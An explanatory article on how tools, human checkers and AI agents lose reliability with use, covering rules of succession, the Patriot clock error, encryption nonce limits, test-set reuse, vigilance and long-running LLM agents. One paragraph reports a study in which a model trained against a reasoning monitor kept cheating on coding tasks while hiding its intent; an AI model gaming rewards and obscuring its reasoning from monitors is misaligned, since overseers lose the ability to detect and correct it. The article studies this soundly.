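# Reliability decay in repeatedly used tools and agents: how earned trust goes out of date and how to model it

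## What is reliability decay, and when does a good record stop being evidence?

Reliability decay is a fall, over time or repeated use, in the probability that something people rely on will do its next task correctly. A pressure gauge drifts out of calibration. A spam filter receives kinds of spam that did not exist when it was built. An inspector tires towards the end of a shift, and an AI agent (a language model that acts through software tools) becomes less likely to follow its instructions as a session grows long. In each case the early good results were real, and they mislead only because people keep using them as evidence after reliability has fallen.

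Engineers, statisticians, economists and computer scientists have all worked on this problem, mostly under different names, so we define our terms here. A *component* is whatever someone relies on repeatedly: an instrument, a program, a model, an agent or a human checker. The *delegator* is the person or system that decides whether to give the component a task and whether to check the result. Either may be a human or a machine. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) also allows for both in its framework for handing tasks to AI agents. *Reliability* is the probability that the component correctly handles its next task of a specified kind. *Decay* is a fall in that probability for the same kind of task.

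Measuring decay also requires a *clock*, the quantity along which the delegator tracks it, such as uses, steps in a session, stored memories or days. Suppose an agent makes more mistakes after the fortieth step of a session but starts afresh every morning. Its decay will be visible when reliability is plotted by step, but its monthly averages will stay flat.

### From a record to a forecast

To forecast from a record of past outcomes, the delegator has to assume something about how the next outcome relates to the earlier ones. The usual assumption is *exchangeability*, which means that the order of the outcomes carries no information and only the counts matter. A delegator who treats 200 outcomes as exchangeable gives the same probability to every sequence with, say, 187 successes and 13 failures, wherever the failures fall. Bruno de Finetti's *La prévision* (1937) is the classic source for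 the idea.

Exchangeability is a weaker assumption than independence. If the delegator regarded the outcomes as independent, they could learn nothing about the next case from past ones. In *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, Fortini and Petrone (2024) explain that the outcomes depend on one another in the observer's probabilities because each brings information about the others, whether or not any physical link connects them. Following de Finetti, they also hold that exchangeability expresses what the observer knows and is not a physical property of the sequence. A delegator who knows how a component wears can therefore have reason enough to give up exchangeability before any late errors appear.

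Under exchangeability, the order of past results cannot affect the forecast. Two components with the same numbers of successes and failures get the same forecast, even if one made all its mistakes in its first week and the other made all of them yesterday. Because decay appears in the order of results, a forecast that assumes exchangeability cannot detect it.

The standard estimate follows in a few lines. Let r be the component's unknown reliability, and suppose that before any trial the delegator holds every value of r between 0 and 1 equally likely (a uniform prior). If r were known, the probability of a particular sequence with s successes in n trials would be r^s × (1 − r)^(n − s). By Bayes's theorem the updated density of r is proportional to that expression, which makes it a Beta distribution with parameters s + 1 and n − s + 1. The probability of success on the next trial is the average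 of r under this density:

∫ r^(s+1) (1 − r)^(n−s) dr ÷ ∫ r^s (1 − r)^(n−s) dr, with both integrals running from 0 to 1.

For whole numbers a and b, the integral of r^a (1 − r)^b over that range equals a! b!/(a + b + 1)!. Substituting this into the numerator and denominator and cancelling gives **(s + 1)/(n + 2)**.

This is Laplace's rule of succession, which amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. *The Rule of Succession* (Zabell, 1989) shows that the rule does not depend on an endless supply of trials. If every possible number of successes in a finite batch is equally likely beforehand, the same formula holds whatever the batch's size.

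Laplace applied the rule of succession to the sunrise. Five thousand years of mornings gave him odds of 1,826,214 to one that the sun would rise the next day, and later writers mocked him for it. A more instructive complaint is that after n successes and no failures, the rule gives a probability of only (n + 1)/(n + z + 1) that the next z trials will all succeed. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) quotes an example from the mathematician Augustus De Morgan, in which the odds after 100 good instances are 1,000 to 101 against the next 1,000 all being good. So even without decay, a spotless record is much stronger evidence that the next use will succeed than that the next thousand all will.

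J. B. S. Haldane's 1932 remedy was to assign some prior probability, one half in the simplest version, to the hypothesis that exceptions never occur. After ten successes, Laplace's rule gives a probability of one half that the next eleven trials will all succeed, while Haldane's gives 23/24. Haldane's approach may suit a mathematical conjecture or perhaps a simple deterministic program. It doesn't help with a component that has already failed once, because a single failure refutes the hypothesis that exceptions never occur.

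De Morgan thought the rule's low figures were minima, which other knowledge could only raise. He was thinking of our confidence that nature follows uniform laws. But when components wear, drift or fill up, the delegator's knowledge of the mechanism is a reason to go below the rule's figure.

### Two hundred invoices

Suppose an agent has checked 200 supplier invoices, and an accountant has since established the right answer for each. The agent got 147 of the first 150 right and 40 of the last 50.

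Pooling all 200 trials, of which 187 were successes, gives an estimated success rate of 188/202, or 0.93. Using only the last fifty gives 41/52, or 0.79. Both calculations are correct, but the first assumes that all 200 outcomes are exchangeable with the next one, while the second assumes this only of the last fifty.

Whether the gap matters depends on what errors cost. Let a correct check gain the delegator G, and let an error lose L, both measured against not using the agent at all. Delegating pays on average when

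r × G − (1 − r) × L > 0, that is, when r > **L/(G + L)**.

The right-hand side is the *delegation threshold*, the lowest reliability at which handing over the task is worth its risk. If an error costs nine times what a success earns, the threshold is 9/10. At 0.93 the agent earns about 0.31 G per invoice, so the delegator should keep using it. At 0.79 it loses about 1.12 G per invoice, so she should stop. The last fifty results are a large enough sample to support stopping, because with a uniform prior they leave only about a 1 per cent chance that reliability is above 0.90.

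A success rate therefore means little without a threshold to compare it with. Alenezi (2026), in *From Determinism to Delegation*, a position paper on software engineering with AI agents, remarks that a 94 per cent success rate can be acceptable in one setting and unusable in another. By the formula above, 0.94 is good enough only if the loss from an error is at most about fifteen times the gain from a success.

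Before discarding the first 150 results, the delegator can test whether order matters. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that if results are exchangeable, their order is a random shuffle once the set of results is given. Thirteen errors scattered at random over 200 invoices would put an average of 3.25 in the last fifty, but there were ten. The chance of ten or more is about 7 in 100,000. If she picked the last fifty because they looked worst, that chance needs correcting for the search. The harshest correction multiplies it by 151, the number of stretches of fifty consecutive invoices in the record, and still gives only about 1 per cent.

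So the results are very unlikely to be exchangeable. A delegator therefore has reason to give recent outcomes more weight, either by gradually discounting old results or by locating a moment of change, but this does not yet show that the agent has got worse.

### What looks like decay and is not

#### Longer tasks

A component can often fail at tasks with many steps even if its reliability at each step stays the same. If a task requires n steps and each succeeds independently with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability p^n. In Alenezi's example, p = 0.95 and n = 20, which gives 0.36. The invoice record could have arisen in the same way. An agent that reads each line correctly 98 per cent of the time gets 98 per cent of one-line invoices right, which matches the first 150 invoices. On eleven-line invoices, it succeeds 0.98^11, or 80 per cent, of the time, which matches the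 last fifty.

Alenezi calls p^n an upper bound in practice because errors are often correlated and can cascade. This seems wrong as a general claim. Suppose the average per-step success rate is 0.95, but every step fails in one run out of twenty and no step fails in the others. Then 95 per cent of runs finish clean, far more than the 36 per cent given by the formula. Cascades only add errors to runs that have already failed. The formula assumes that errors are independent and occur at a constant rate, and the share of real runs that finish clean may be higher or lower than it predicts.

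To tell compounding errors from decay, the delegator needs a log of individual steps as well as finished tasks. She compares the failure rate at step 3 with the rate at step 18, counting only runs that were free of error up to that step. If the rate is constant (a flat hazard, in reliability engineering), length alone explains the lower success on long tasks. If the rate rises with the step number while the steps stay similar in kind, the agent is decaying within the run.

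#### Harder tasks

The mix of work may change while the component stays the same. For example, an agent might be right on 99 per cent of domestic invoices and 70 per cent of foreign-currency ones. If 5 of the first 150 invoices were foreign and 33 of the last 50 were, we would expect it to get about 147 of the first 150 right but only about 40 of the last 50, even though its reliability on each kind of invoice had not changed.

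The delegator can address this by sorting the record by kind of task and looking for a trend within each kind. This requires an assumption de Finetti called *partial exchangeability*, under which the order of results doesn't matter within each kind, but results can't be swapped between kinds. According to *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic* (2016), he regarded it as a type of inference by analogy, in which results on one kind of case may still be evidence about another, though less directly.

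Sorting works only if someone recorded the feature that makes a task hard, and often nobody did. The delegator can instead give the last fifty invoices to a fresh copy of the agent, with no session history or stored memories. If the fresh copy gets 49 right where the used one got 40, the used copy's accumulated history or memories caused the drop. If it also gets about 40, harder invoices are the more likely cause, though a change to every copy, such as an update to the underlying model, would give the same result. To tell these two causes apart, she needs a fixed set of old invoices that have known answers and that the agent has not kept in memory. She retests the agent on this set periodically, and because the invoices stay the same, a falling score can't be due to harder tasks.

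#### A lucky start

Components are often chosen for their early success, and that selection alone can make their reliability appear to decline. Suppose a firm tests 100 agents on 20 invoices each, and every agent has a true reliability of 0.90. About twelve will get all 20 right, since 0.9^20 is 0.12. If the firm keeps those twelve, they will average about 45 correct on their next 50 invoices. Their recorded accuracy will fall from 100 to 90 per cent, although their true reliability hasn't changed. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

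Laplace's rule reduces the error, but its estimate after 20 successes in 20 trials is 21/22, or about 0.95, which is still too high. A firm that knew the field's average would do better to start from a prior centred near 0.90 than from a uniform one.

If a component was selected partly by luck, its results drop immediately after selection and then stay level, whereas the results of a component that decays gradually keep falling. The rejected agents scored below 0.90 on average in the trial, so they should improve slightly on a second trial if luck affected the scores, and decay would not cause that improvement. It is sounder to leave the trial results out of the comparison and judge the component only on its results after it was hired. In the invoice case, the shuffle calculation has already made luck a poor explanation, at least for a single agent that nobody picked out because its record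 looked odd. The calculation doesn't rule out longer or harder invoices, which would also bunch the errors at the end.

### Trust and reputation

Different delegators can reasonably use the invoice agent's record in different ways. Tomašev and colleagues separate *reputation*, the public and verifiable history of an agent's performance, from *trust*, which is private to the delegator and depends on the context. They use "trust" for both the delegator's degree of belief that the agent will do the task properly and the threshold that this belief must reach. Decay changes the belief but not the threshold. A firm whose errors cost only three times what a success earns has a threshold of 0.75, so it can accept the estimate of 0.79, agree that the agent has probably got worse, and keep using it.

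A reputation can mislead even when reliability has not decayed. Tomašev and colleagues point out that an agent can inflate its record by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks, and that a tamper-proof ledger does not prevent this. When such an agent takes on a hard task and fails, its reliability appears to collapse, even though the agent has not changed. They also observe that higher trust lets a delegator do less monitoring and verification. As a result, a component with a good record gets the fewest checks, and its decline can go unmeasured the longest.

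A shared record is more useful when it lists each outcome with its date, kind of task and number of steps. A delegator who has never used the agent can then group the invoices by kind and length, and test whether the order of successes and failures suggests a change in reliability. If the record gives only a total of 187 successes out of 200, she can calculate an overall success rate of about 0.93 but can't tell that the rate over the last fifty tasks was 0.79.

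## Why do some tools get worse because they are used?

A dated record can show that the invoice agent's reliability fell but not why. The work itself may have caused the decline. Use can leave errors in a component, reduce a safety margin, reveal information that had to stay hidden, or tire a human checker. The cause determines which measure of time or use the decay follows, and which *reset*, meaning an action that restores some or all of the lost reliability, will work. Restarting the computer fixes one of the faults described below but can cause another.

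### Errors that build up inside a running machine

On 25 February 1991 a Patriot air-defence battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a US General Accounting Office (GAO) report to Congress, traces the failure to the way the battery's computer kept time.

The computer counted tenths of a second since it was switched on. To predict where the radar should look next, it had to convert this whole number to a real number, and its registers held only 24 bits. The conversion lost a little precision, and the error grew in proportion to running time. A short calculation reproduces GAO's figures. One tenth has no finite binary expansion, and cutting it off after 23 binary places makes it too small by about 0.000000095. After a hundred hours, or 3.6 million tenths of a second, the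 clock is off by about 0.34 seconds.

The radar confirmed a target only inside a small region of sky called the range gate. The computer placed the gate using the target's speed and the time of the last sighting, so an error in the time moved the gate off the target.

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
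| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

Officials told GAO that the system would lose track of a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50 per cent. Israeli recordings showed a 20 per cent shift after 8 hours, which extrapolates to 50 per cent at about 20 hours, and the Dhahran battery had been running for more than 100 hours.

The computer needed only the interval between two sightings, so nearly the same error should have affected both readings and cancelled out. According to the numerical analyst Robert Skeel, writing in *SIAM News* in 1992, the errors no longer cancelled because an earlier software change had put a more accurate conversion into some parts of the program and left the old one in others.

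The failure depended on hours since the last restart, which nobody was monitoring, so a count of past interceptions would not have predicted it. If every earlier engagement had come within 20 hours of a restart, the battery could have tracked every target and still been certain to fail at hour 100. The designers had expected the Patriot to stay in one place for only a few hours, and Army officials assumed that users were not running it for 8 hours or more at a time. On 21 February the project office warned users about "very long run times" but didn't say how long was too long. Corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

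A reboot took 60 to 90 seconds, reset the clock to zero and would have restored full accuracy. The Army also modified the software six times during the conflict, and each installation required shutting a battery down for at least an hour or two, which presumably reset the clock too. The batteries most at risk were therefore those that had run longest without needing a restart.

A program that runs for weeks can accumulate unreleased memory, locked files, corrupted data and rounding errors until it slows down or crashes. Engineers call this *software aging*. *Software rejuvenation* (Huang, Kintala and colleagues, 1995) proposed stopping such a program gracefully and immediately restarting it in a clean internal state, at the least busy time of day if it is a server. *Analysis of software rejuvenation using Markov regenerative stochastic petri net* (Garg, Telek and colleagues, 1995) modelled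 servers that age through repeated and sometimes faulty use by many clients, and described restarting as a way to prevent or at least postpone crashes.

A restart only postpones failure. It restores the program's working state but leaves the defect in place, so the same decay begins again with the next request. Only a repair, such as the corrected software for the Patriot missile system, removes the cause. A restart also interrupts service, and it helps only if a long-running program is more likely to fail than a freshly started one.

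### A safety margin that shrinks with each use

AES-GCM is a widely used encryption method that hides a message and lets the receiver detect tampering. Each encryption needs a secret key and a *nonce*, a value that must not be used twice with the same key. NIST's *Special Publication 800-38D*, the US standard for the method, describes this rule as almost as important as keeping the key secret, because a single repeat may let an attacker forge messages.

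Many systems pick a 96-bit nonce at random for each message. Nothing then rules out a repeat, and the chance of one grows with use. Among Q nonces there are Q(Q − 1)/2 pairs, and any given pair matches with probability 2^−96. The probability of at least one match is therefore at most

Q(Q − 1)/2 × 2^−96, which is less than Q²/2^97.

This is the calculation behind the birthday problem, in which a surprisingly small group is likely to include two people with the same birthday. NIST requires the probability of a repeat to be at most 2^−32. *DNDK-GCM* (Gueron, 2024) points out that this allows 2^32.5 encryptions, or about 6 billion. NIST's limit for random nonces is the rounder figure of 2^32, about 4.3 billion, where the probability of a repeat is at most one in 8.6 billion.

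Because Q is squared, going well over the limit greatly increases the chance of a repeat. At 2^40 encryptions the bound is about one in 131,000, and at 2^48 the true probability of a repeat is about 39 per cent.

Nobody could detect this decay from a record of results. If no nonce has repeated after Q encryptions, the chance that the next one will is Q/2^96. That chance grows linearly with use, but it is too small for anyone to observe the increase. A repeat doesn't cause a visible error either, since the message still encrypts and decrypts normally. Four billion successful encryptions are therefore no evidence that a key has any margin left, so the delegator has to count uses and calculate the risk.

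Counting encryptions takes some care because the limit applies to the key, across all the devices that share it. In NIST's example, 1,024 devices share one key, and each may perform about 4.2 million encryptions. An engineer looking at only one device would see a small number and might conclude that the key was nearly new. A key reaches the limit in about 50 days at a combined rate of a thousand encryptions a second, and in 72 minutes at a million a second.

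Such rates are now a practical concern. NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2025) acknowledged that heavy users may have to change keys frequently, which participants at two workshops had called a significant problem. NIST's *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) proposes a wider variant with 192-bit nonces and up to 2^64 encryptions per key, though NIST had not yet drafted the revised standard in June 2026. Other ciphers of this type have limits too. Günther, Thomson and Wood (2023), in *Usage Limits on AEAD Algorithms*, warn generally that excessive use of one key can help an attacker break confidentiality and integrity.

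A new key restores the whole margin, because reusing a nonce is dangerous only with the same key. Restarting the device doesn't restore any of it and can cause a repeat. Some devices use a counter instead of random nonces, which prevents repeats until the counter runs out. But if a power failure returns the counter to an earlier value, the device will reuse a nonce in its next message. NIST therefore requires a device that can't recover its place in the count to stop encrypting until it has a new key.

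### A test set that people consult too often

Developers usually estimate a model's accuracy on examples kept out of training, called the test set or *holdout set*. The test set is reliable when this estimate is close to the model's accuracy on new data. The first estimate is trustworthy because nobody used those examples to build the model. If the developers use the score to adjust the model and then test it again on the same examples, the adjusted model depends partly on the test set, and the new estimate may be too high.

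Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, show how large the error can get. Take n examples with d measured attributes, all of them random noise with a true average of zero. For each attribute, the analyst asks whether the sample average is above or below zero. She then adds up all the attributes, flipping the sign of those that came out below, divides by √d so that the total has the same spread as a single attribute, and asks for its average. The true answer is zero. In the sample, however, each attribute's average misses zero by about √(2/(πn)), and her choice of signs makes all those misses point the same way. The expected answer is

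√(2/π) × √(d/n).

After k questions on n examples, the error can be of order √(k/n). With 10,000 examples and 10,000 attributes, it is 0.80. If she had fixed 10,000 such combinations in advance, the worst error among them would probably have been about 0.04, so nearly all the error comes from choosing the last question based on the earlier answers.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a simulation that is closer to what developers do. The training and holdout sets each had 10,000 examples with 10,000 attributes, and the labels were coin flips, so no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50 per cent. The analyst kept only attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was larger than typical noise, then built a classifier that took a vote across 500 of them. It scored over 63 per cent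 on the holdout set.

That figure can be worked out by hand. About one useless attribute in twenty passes the filter by luck, or roughly 500 out of 10,000. On the holdout set, the attributes that pass have an average correlation of about 1.5/√n, because the filter removed the weaker ones. Summing 500 of these puts the average vote 1.5 × √(500/10,000), or 0.34, standard deviations on the correct side of zero. A normally distributed vote with that average is correct 63 per cent of the time.

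A fresh test set restores reliability completely, but buying one for every adaptive step would be very expensive. Dwork and colleagues' Thresholdout algorithm makes each set last longer by revealing less of it. When an analyst submits a model, the algorithm compares its scores on the training and holdout sets. If the scores roughly agree, she gets back only the training score. If they differ by more than a threshold, she gets the holdout score with random noise added. After a fixed number of these noisy answers, the algorithm stops answering altogether. This limit is calculated in advance, as it is for an encryption key, but only queries that expose overfitting count toward it.

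It is less clear how much this happens in practice. Dwork and colleagues point to Kaggle's machine-learning competitions, where entrants see their scores on one test set throughout and the organisers rank them on another at the end. Comparing the two scores often shows substantial overfitting to the first set.

Evidence from image recognition, by contrast, suggests that repeated use did not make the benchmarks less reliable. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018), in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, built a new test set for a benchmark that researchers had been using for years to choose their models. They followed the original procedure as closely as they could, and accuracy still fell by 4 to 10 per cent. But the newest models lost less than the older ones. If reuse were the cause, we would expect them to lose the most, since their designers had the most past results to learn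 from. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) extends the exercise to the much larger ImageNet benchmark and reports almost the same ranking of models on the old and new images. Each point of improvement on the old test set went with more than a point on the new one. The paper's explanation is that the new images were slightly harder.

Most of the drop probably came from a change in the mix of work, like the foreign-currency invoices, rather than from decay. The √(k/n) error arises when an analyst collects thousands of separate facts about noise and adds them up. People building image classifiers mostly learned one number per model, and many of the improvements they were looking for were larger than the noise. The formula is best read as a warning about what heavy reuse can do. A delegator who sees a lower score on a new test set should check the difficulty of the new examples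 before blaming the old set. The replications also show a drawback of this reset: scores on a fresh set may not be comparable with the earlier record, even when the people collecting it try hard to match the original.

### A measure that becomes a target

A *reward model* is trained to predict which answers human raters would prefer. Developers use its scores to train language models because asking people about every answer would be too slow. The training favours any answer that scores well, including answers the reward model overrates.

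Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). To avoid the cost of human ratings, they used a large reward model's scores as the measure of true quality and trained smaller reward models on its judgements. They then optimised answers against a small model and graded the results with the large one. Both scores rose at first, but with further optimisation the small model's score kept rising while the large model's fell.

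They measured optimisation by a distance d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as the distribution of answers moves away from the starting model's. Two curves fitted the gain in true quality well:

- for picking the best of n answers, d × (α − βd);
- for reinforcement learning, d × (α − β log d).

Here α describes the initial benefit of optimising, and β describes how quickly the reward model's mistakes outweigh that benefit. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The second peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 1/4 in the first curve, true quality is highest when the developer picks the best of about 150 answers. If the curve held that far, picking the best of 24 million would be no better than taking the first answer.

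The reward model doesn't change during this process, and a fresh copy would give identical scores. A delegator who applied the fresh-copy test from the invoice example would therefore correctly suspect harder tasks. The optimisation made the tasks harder by steadily selecting answers that the reward model scores wrongly. The model's accuracy therefore falls with the amount of selection, not the number of answers scored. A firm could have the model grade a million answers for a report without making it less accurate, provided nobody uses the grades for selection or training.

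Resetting a reward model also differs from resetting a test set. New examples of the old kind will not help much, because the errors lie in the unusual answers that optimisation has found, and people have to label some of those. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi studied repeated rounds of such retraining in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025). Overoptimisation tended to shrink from round to round as the reward models came closer to the true preferences, but the gains in quality shrank too. Restarting the language model from its original version in each round was robust, while runs that used other starting points often failed to recover from early overoptimisation, even with a retrained reward model.

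Monitors can fail in the same way. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used one language model to read another's written reasoning and catch it cheating on programming tasks. The monitor was useful until they made its verdict part of the training reward and optimised hard. The trained model still cheated, but its reasoning no longer revealed the intention. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the same check both to detect bad behaviour and to train it away.

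### Tiredness in human checkers

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long radar operators could search for submarines before they started to miss them. Norman Mackworth tested this and reported the results in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). For two hours, his volunteers watched a pointer move round a blank dial in one-second steps and pressed a key whenever it made a double jump. There were about a dozen double jumps in each half-hour. The volunteers missed about 15 per cent of them in the first half-hour and more than 25 per cent in each later one. Psychologists call this fall in detection the *vigilance decrement*. Most of the fall came early, so a checker's average over a whole shift would hide it.

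A watcher who misses more signals may see as well as before but have become more cautious about reporting them. Signal detection theory treats the ability to tell signals from noise separately from the willingness to report a signal. Under that theory, a rise in misses from 15 to 27 per cent and a fall in false alarms from 7 to 3 per cent fit a change in caution alone. Where false alarms are harmful, the watcher may even be more useful to the delegator at the end of the shift than at the start. In *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* (2021), McCarley and Yamani tried to separate the possible causes of the decline in detection, and attributed it to a mixture of greater caution, lapses of attention and reduced sensitivity.

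Researchers also disagree about what causes these changes. Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews argued in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (2008) that monitoring drains a limited supply of mental resources. Thomson, Besner and Smilek proposed in 2015 that the supply stays the same but people gradually lose control over it, so more of it goes to mind-wandering. Mackworth found that a telephone message halfway through the watch, asking the volunteer to do better, brought performance back up for a time, which is hard to explain by depletion alone.

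The size of the decrement outside the laboratory is also in doubt. In *Fatigue and Vigilance in Medical Experts Detecting Breast Cancer* (2024), Taylor-Phillips and colleagues analysed the work of 360 experts who read the mammograms of more than a million women. The readers' sensitivity to cancer did not change significantly with time on the task. They became faster and raised fewer false alarms, so their overall accuracy improved. Their expertise and familiarity with the work may explain much of the difference from volunteers watching a dial. A delegator shouldn't apply Mackworth's percentages to a professional checker without measuring that checker's hits and false alarms by time on shift.

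Rest worked as a reset in Mackworth's experiments, where volunteers who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour off stayed close to their initial level. It is less clearly the right remedy for a checker who has only become more cautious. She may need feedback on what she has missed, or a clearer explanation of the consequences of a miss.

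## Why do language-model agents get worse during one long task?

A language model's parameters normally stay fixed during a task, but its *context*, the text it reads before each new answer, changes. The context includes the instructions, any tool results and usually the model's own earlier answers. If an agent is less reliable at the hundredth step than at the first, the cause is probably in that text or in the files the agent has been changing.

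Controlled experiments show that a longer context can lower reliability and mistakes in the context can lower it further. The better-known figures on agents failing at long tasks are weaker evidence of decay, because many of them would look much the same if the error rate per step were constant.

### Keeping a running total

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, designed a task that is difficult only because it is long. The model receives a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. Each turn, it gets one word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. The dictionary supplies all the knowledge the task needs and the sequence of words supplies the plan, so the model only has to carry it out. Models were almost perfect at lookup alone and at addition alone, even over many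 turns. They had more trouble when they also had to keep track of the total.

There were two main measures. *Step accuracy* is the share of runs in which the model updates the total correctly at a given step, even if the total it started from was wrong. *Task accuracy* is the share of runs with no mistake up to that step. Suppose the correct totals are 10, 15 and 22, and the model reports 10, 16 and 23. It made one mistake, at step 2. Step 3 counts as correct for step accuracy because the model correctly added 7, but the run counts as a failure for task accuracy from step 2 onward.

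Since small risks compound over a long task, only a fall in step accuracy can be a sign of decay.

Sinha and colleagues first tested models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families without letting them write out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first step. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50 per cent task accuracy within 15 turns.

That figure alone doesn't show decay. With a constant step accuracy p, task accuracy falls to one half after ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps, which is 15 steps for p = 0.955 and 69 steps for p = 0.99. But step accuracy also fell over the turns, which a constant error rate can't explain. Some of that fall may reflect harder sums. The first step needs no addition because the total starts at zero, but by turn 100 the total is typically several hundred away from zero.

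### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

To find out why step accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues replaced the earlier answers in the models' histories with artificial ones, choosing what share would be wrong, and then measured accuracy at turn 100. Every version of the history had the same number of turns, so any difference in accuracy had to come from the errors.

Even when the history contained no errors, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, which they attribute to the length of the context. Accuracy fell further as they injected more errors into the history. They call this second effect *self-conditioning*, meaning that a model becomes more likely to make mistakes when its context contains its own earlier mistakes. They suggest this happens because language models learn to predict how a text is likely to continue, and a transcript full of wrong answers is likely to continue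 with another one.

Larger models lost less accuracy as tasks got longer, but they were no better at handling earlier errors. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which all have more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when their history contained no errors. Their accuracy still dropped as the share of injected errors rose.

Self-conditioning can't explain why Qwen3-32B failed within 15 turns, though, because task accuracy counts a run as failed from its first mistake, and before that mistake the model has no errors of its own in its context. Self-conditioning matters when work continues after a mistake. If the invoice agent checks fifty invoices in one session, an early error could make it less accurate on all the later ones.

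This also limits the log comparison suggested earlier for telling decay from compounding. It counts only runs that are still free of error, so it can show the effect of length but not self-conditioning. Adding the runs with errors would confuse self-conditioning with difficulty, since those runs may have had harder invoices. Injecting errors avoids this problem because the experimenter chooses which histories contain them.

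#### Does thinking remove the effect?

Developers train thinking models to write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. With thinking turned on, however, the Qwen3 models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer in the context was wrong. Asking an ordinary model to reason step by step did not keep its accuracy stable.

Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained the thinking models to aim for success rather than a likely continuation. The software also deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, which may have made each turn more independent. They read the models' reasoning and found that it didn't refer back to earlier answers. If that is what protected the models, the protection may not extend to tasks where an agent has to use its earlier output, such as revising a program it has just written.

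This result comes from a narrow range of models, and Qwen3 was the only thinking model tested with injected errors. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were given a different test, which measured how many additions a model could complete in a single turn with at least 80 per cent accuracy. GPT-5 completed 2,176 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. These scores don't measure how a model responds to its own past mistakes.

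Later evidence from a wider set of models makes a general cure look less likely. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 proprietary and open-weight models on eight reasoning tasks with failed attempts in the context. Performance dropped by 10 to 20 per cent, and the new answers tended to repeat the structure of the old errors. Neither outside feedback nor successful self-checking eliminated the effect. The two studies may disagree because a failed attempt at a problem is probably harder to ignore than an old running total.

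#### Removing or correcting the mistakes

The most direct reset is to delete old turns. Sinha and colleagues kept only the most recent turns in Gemma3-12B's context and found that the model stayed accurate for longer. Deleting turns removes errors and also shortens the context, so the result doesn't show which change helped. The method also suits the running-total task unusually well, because the latest total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns, but it doesn't correct a total that is already wrong.

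Asking models to recheck their earlier work was less successful. Gemma3 models improved at first, but the extra text filled their context sooner and their accuracy collapsed. The thinking Qwen3 models hardly improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the recheck.

Models may also be poor at challenging text that they take to be their own. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) describes an experiment on school-style mathematics problems in which the same wrong claim appeared either in the model's own reasoning or in a message labelled as coming from a user, a tool or memory. Models often rejected the claim when it carried an outside label, but rarely when it appeared in their own reasoning. However, the experiment counted only explicit rejections, and models often worked out the right answer without mentioning the error. Relabelling the claim led models to point out the error more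 often, but did not make their final answers more accurate.

Agents sometimes recover from mistakes without help. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined errors that agents made after recovering from an earlier one. The agents recovered from 56.8 per cent of these later errors overall, and from 76.0 per cent of those of the same type as the earlier error. The paper attributes the difference to experience. It could also arise because some types of error are easy to fix, so an agent that fixed one would probably have fixed the next anyway.

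It is uncertain how much self-conditioning contributes to failures in ordinary agent work. Sinha and colleagues read annotated records of failed runs from three agent benchmarks and judged that something similar occurred in about 20 per cent of failures on GAIA, 33 per cent on WebShop and 48 per cent on ALFWorld. These figures depend on the readers' judgement because an agent that repeats a mistake may be copying its earlier behaviour or may not know how to do the task.

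### Damage that builds up in a document

An agent's mistakes can also persist in the files it edits. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured this with DELEGATE-52, a benchmark covering 52 professional domains, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. They tested 19 models on real documents, mostly 2,000 to 5,000 tokens long (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). Each document came with related files that were irrelevant to the edits.

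Checking thousands of edits by hand would be very expensive, so the benchmark uses edits that can be undone. In one example, the model splits an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense. Then, in a new session, it merges them back into one ledger in date order. If it does both perfectly, the result matches the original ledger. A program written for each domain scores the match from 0 to 100 per cent, ignoring differences that don't affect the meaning. The main test chains ten of these round trips, which makes 20 interactions.

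After 20 interactions, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4 had lost about 25 per cent of document content on average. The average loss across all 19 models was about 50 per cent. Python programming was the only domain in which most models scored at least 98 per cent.

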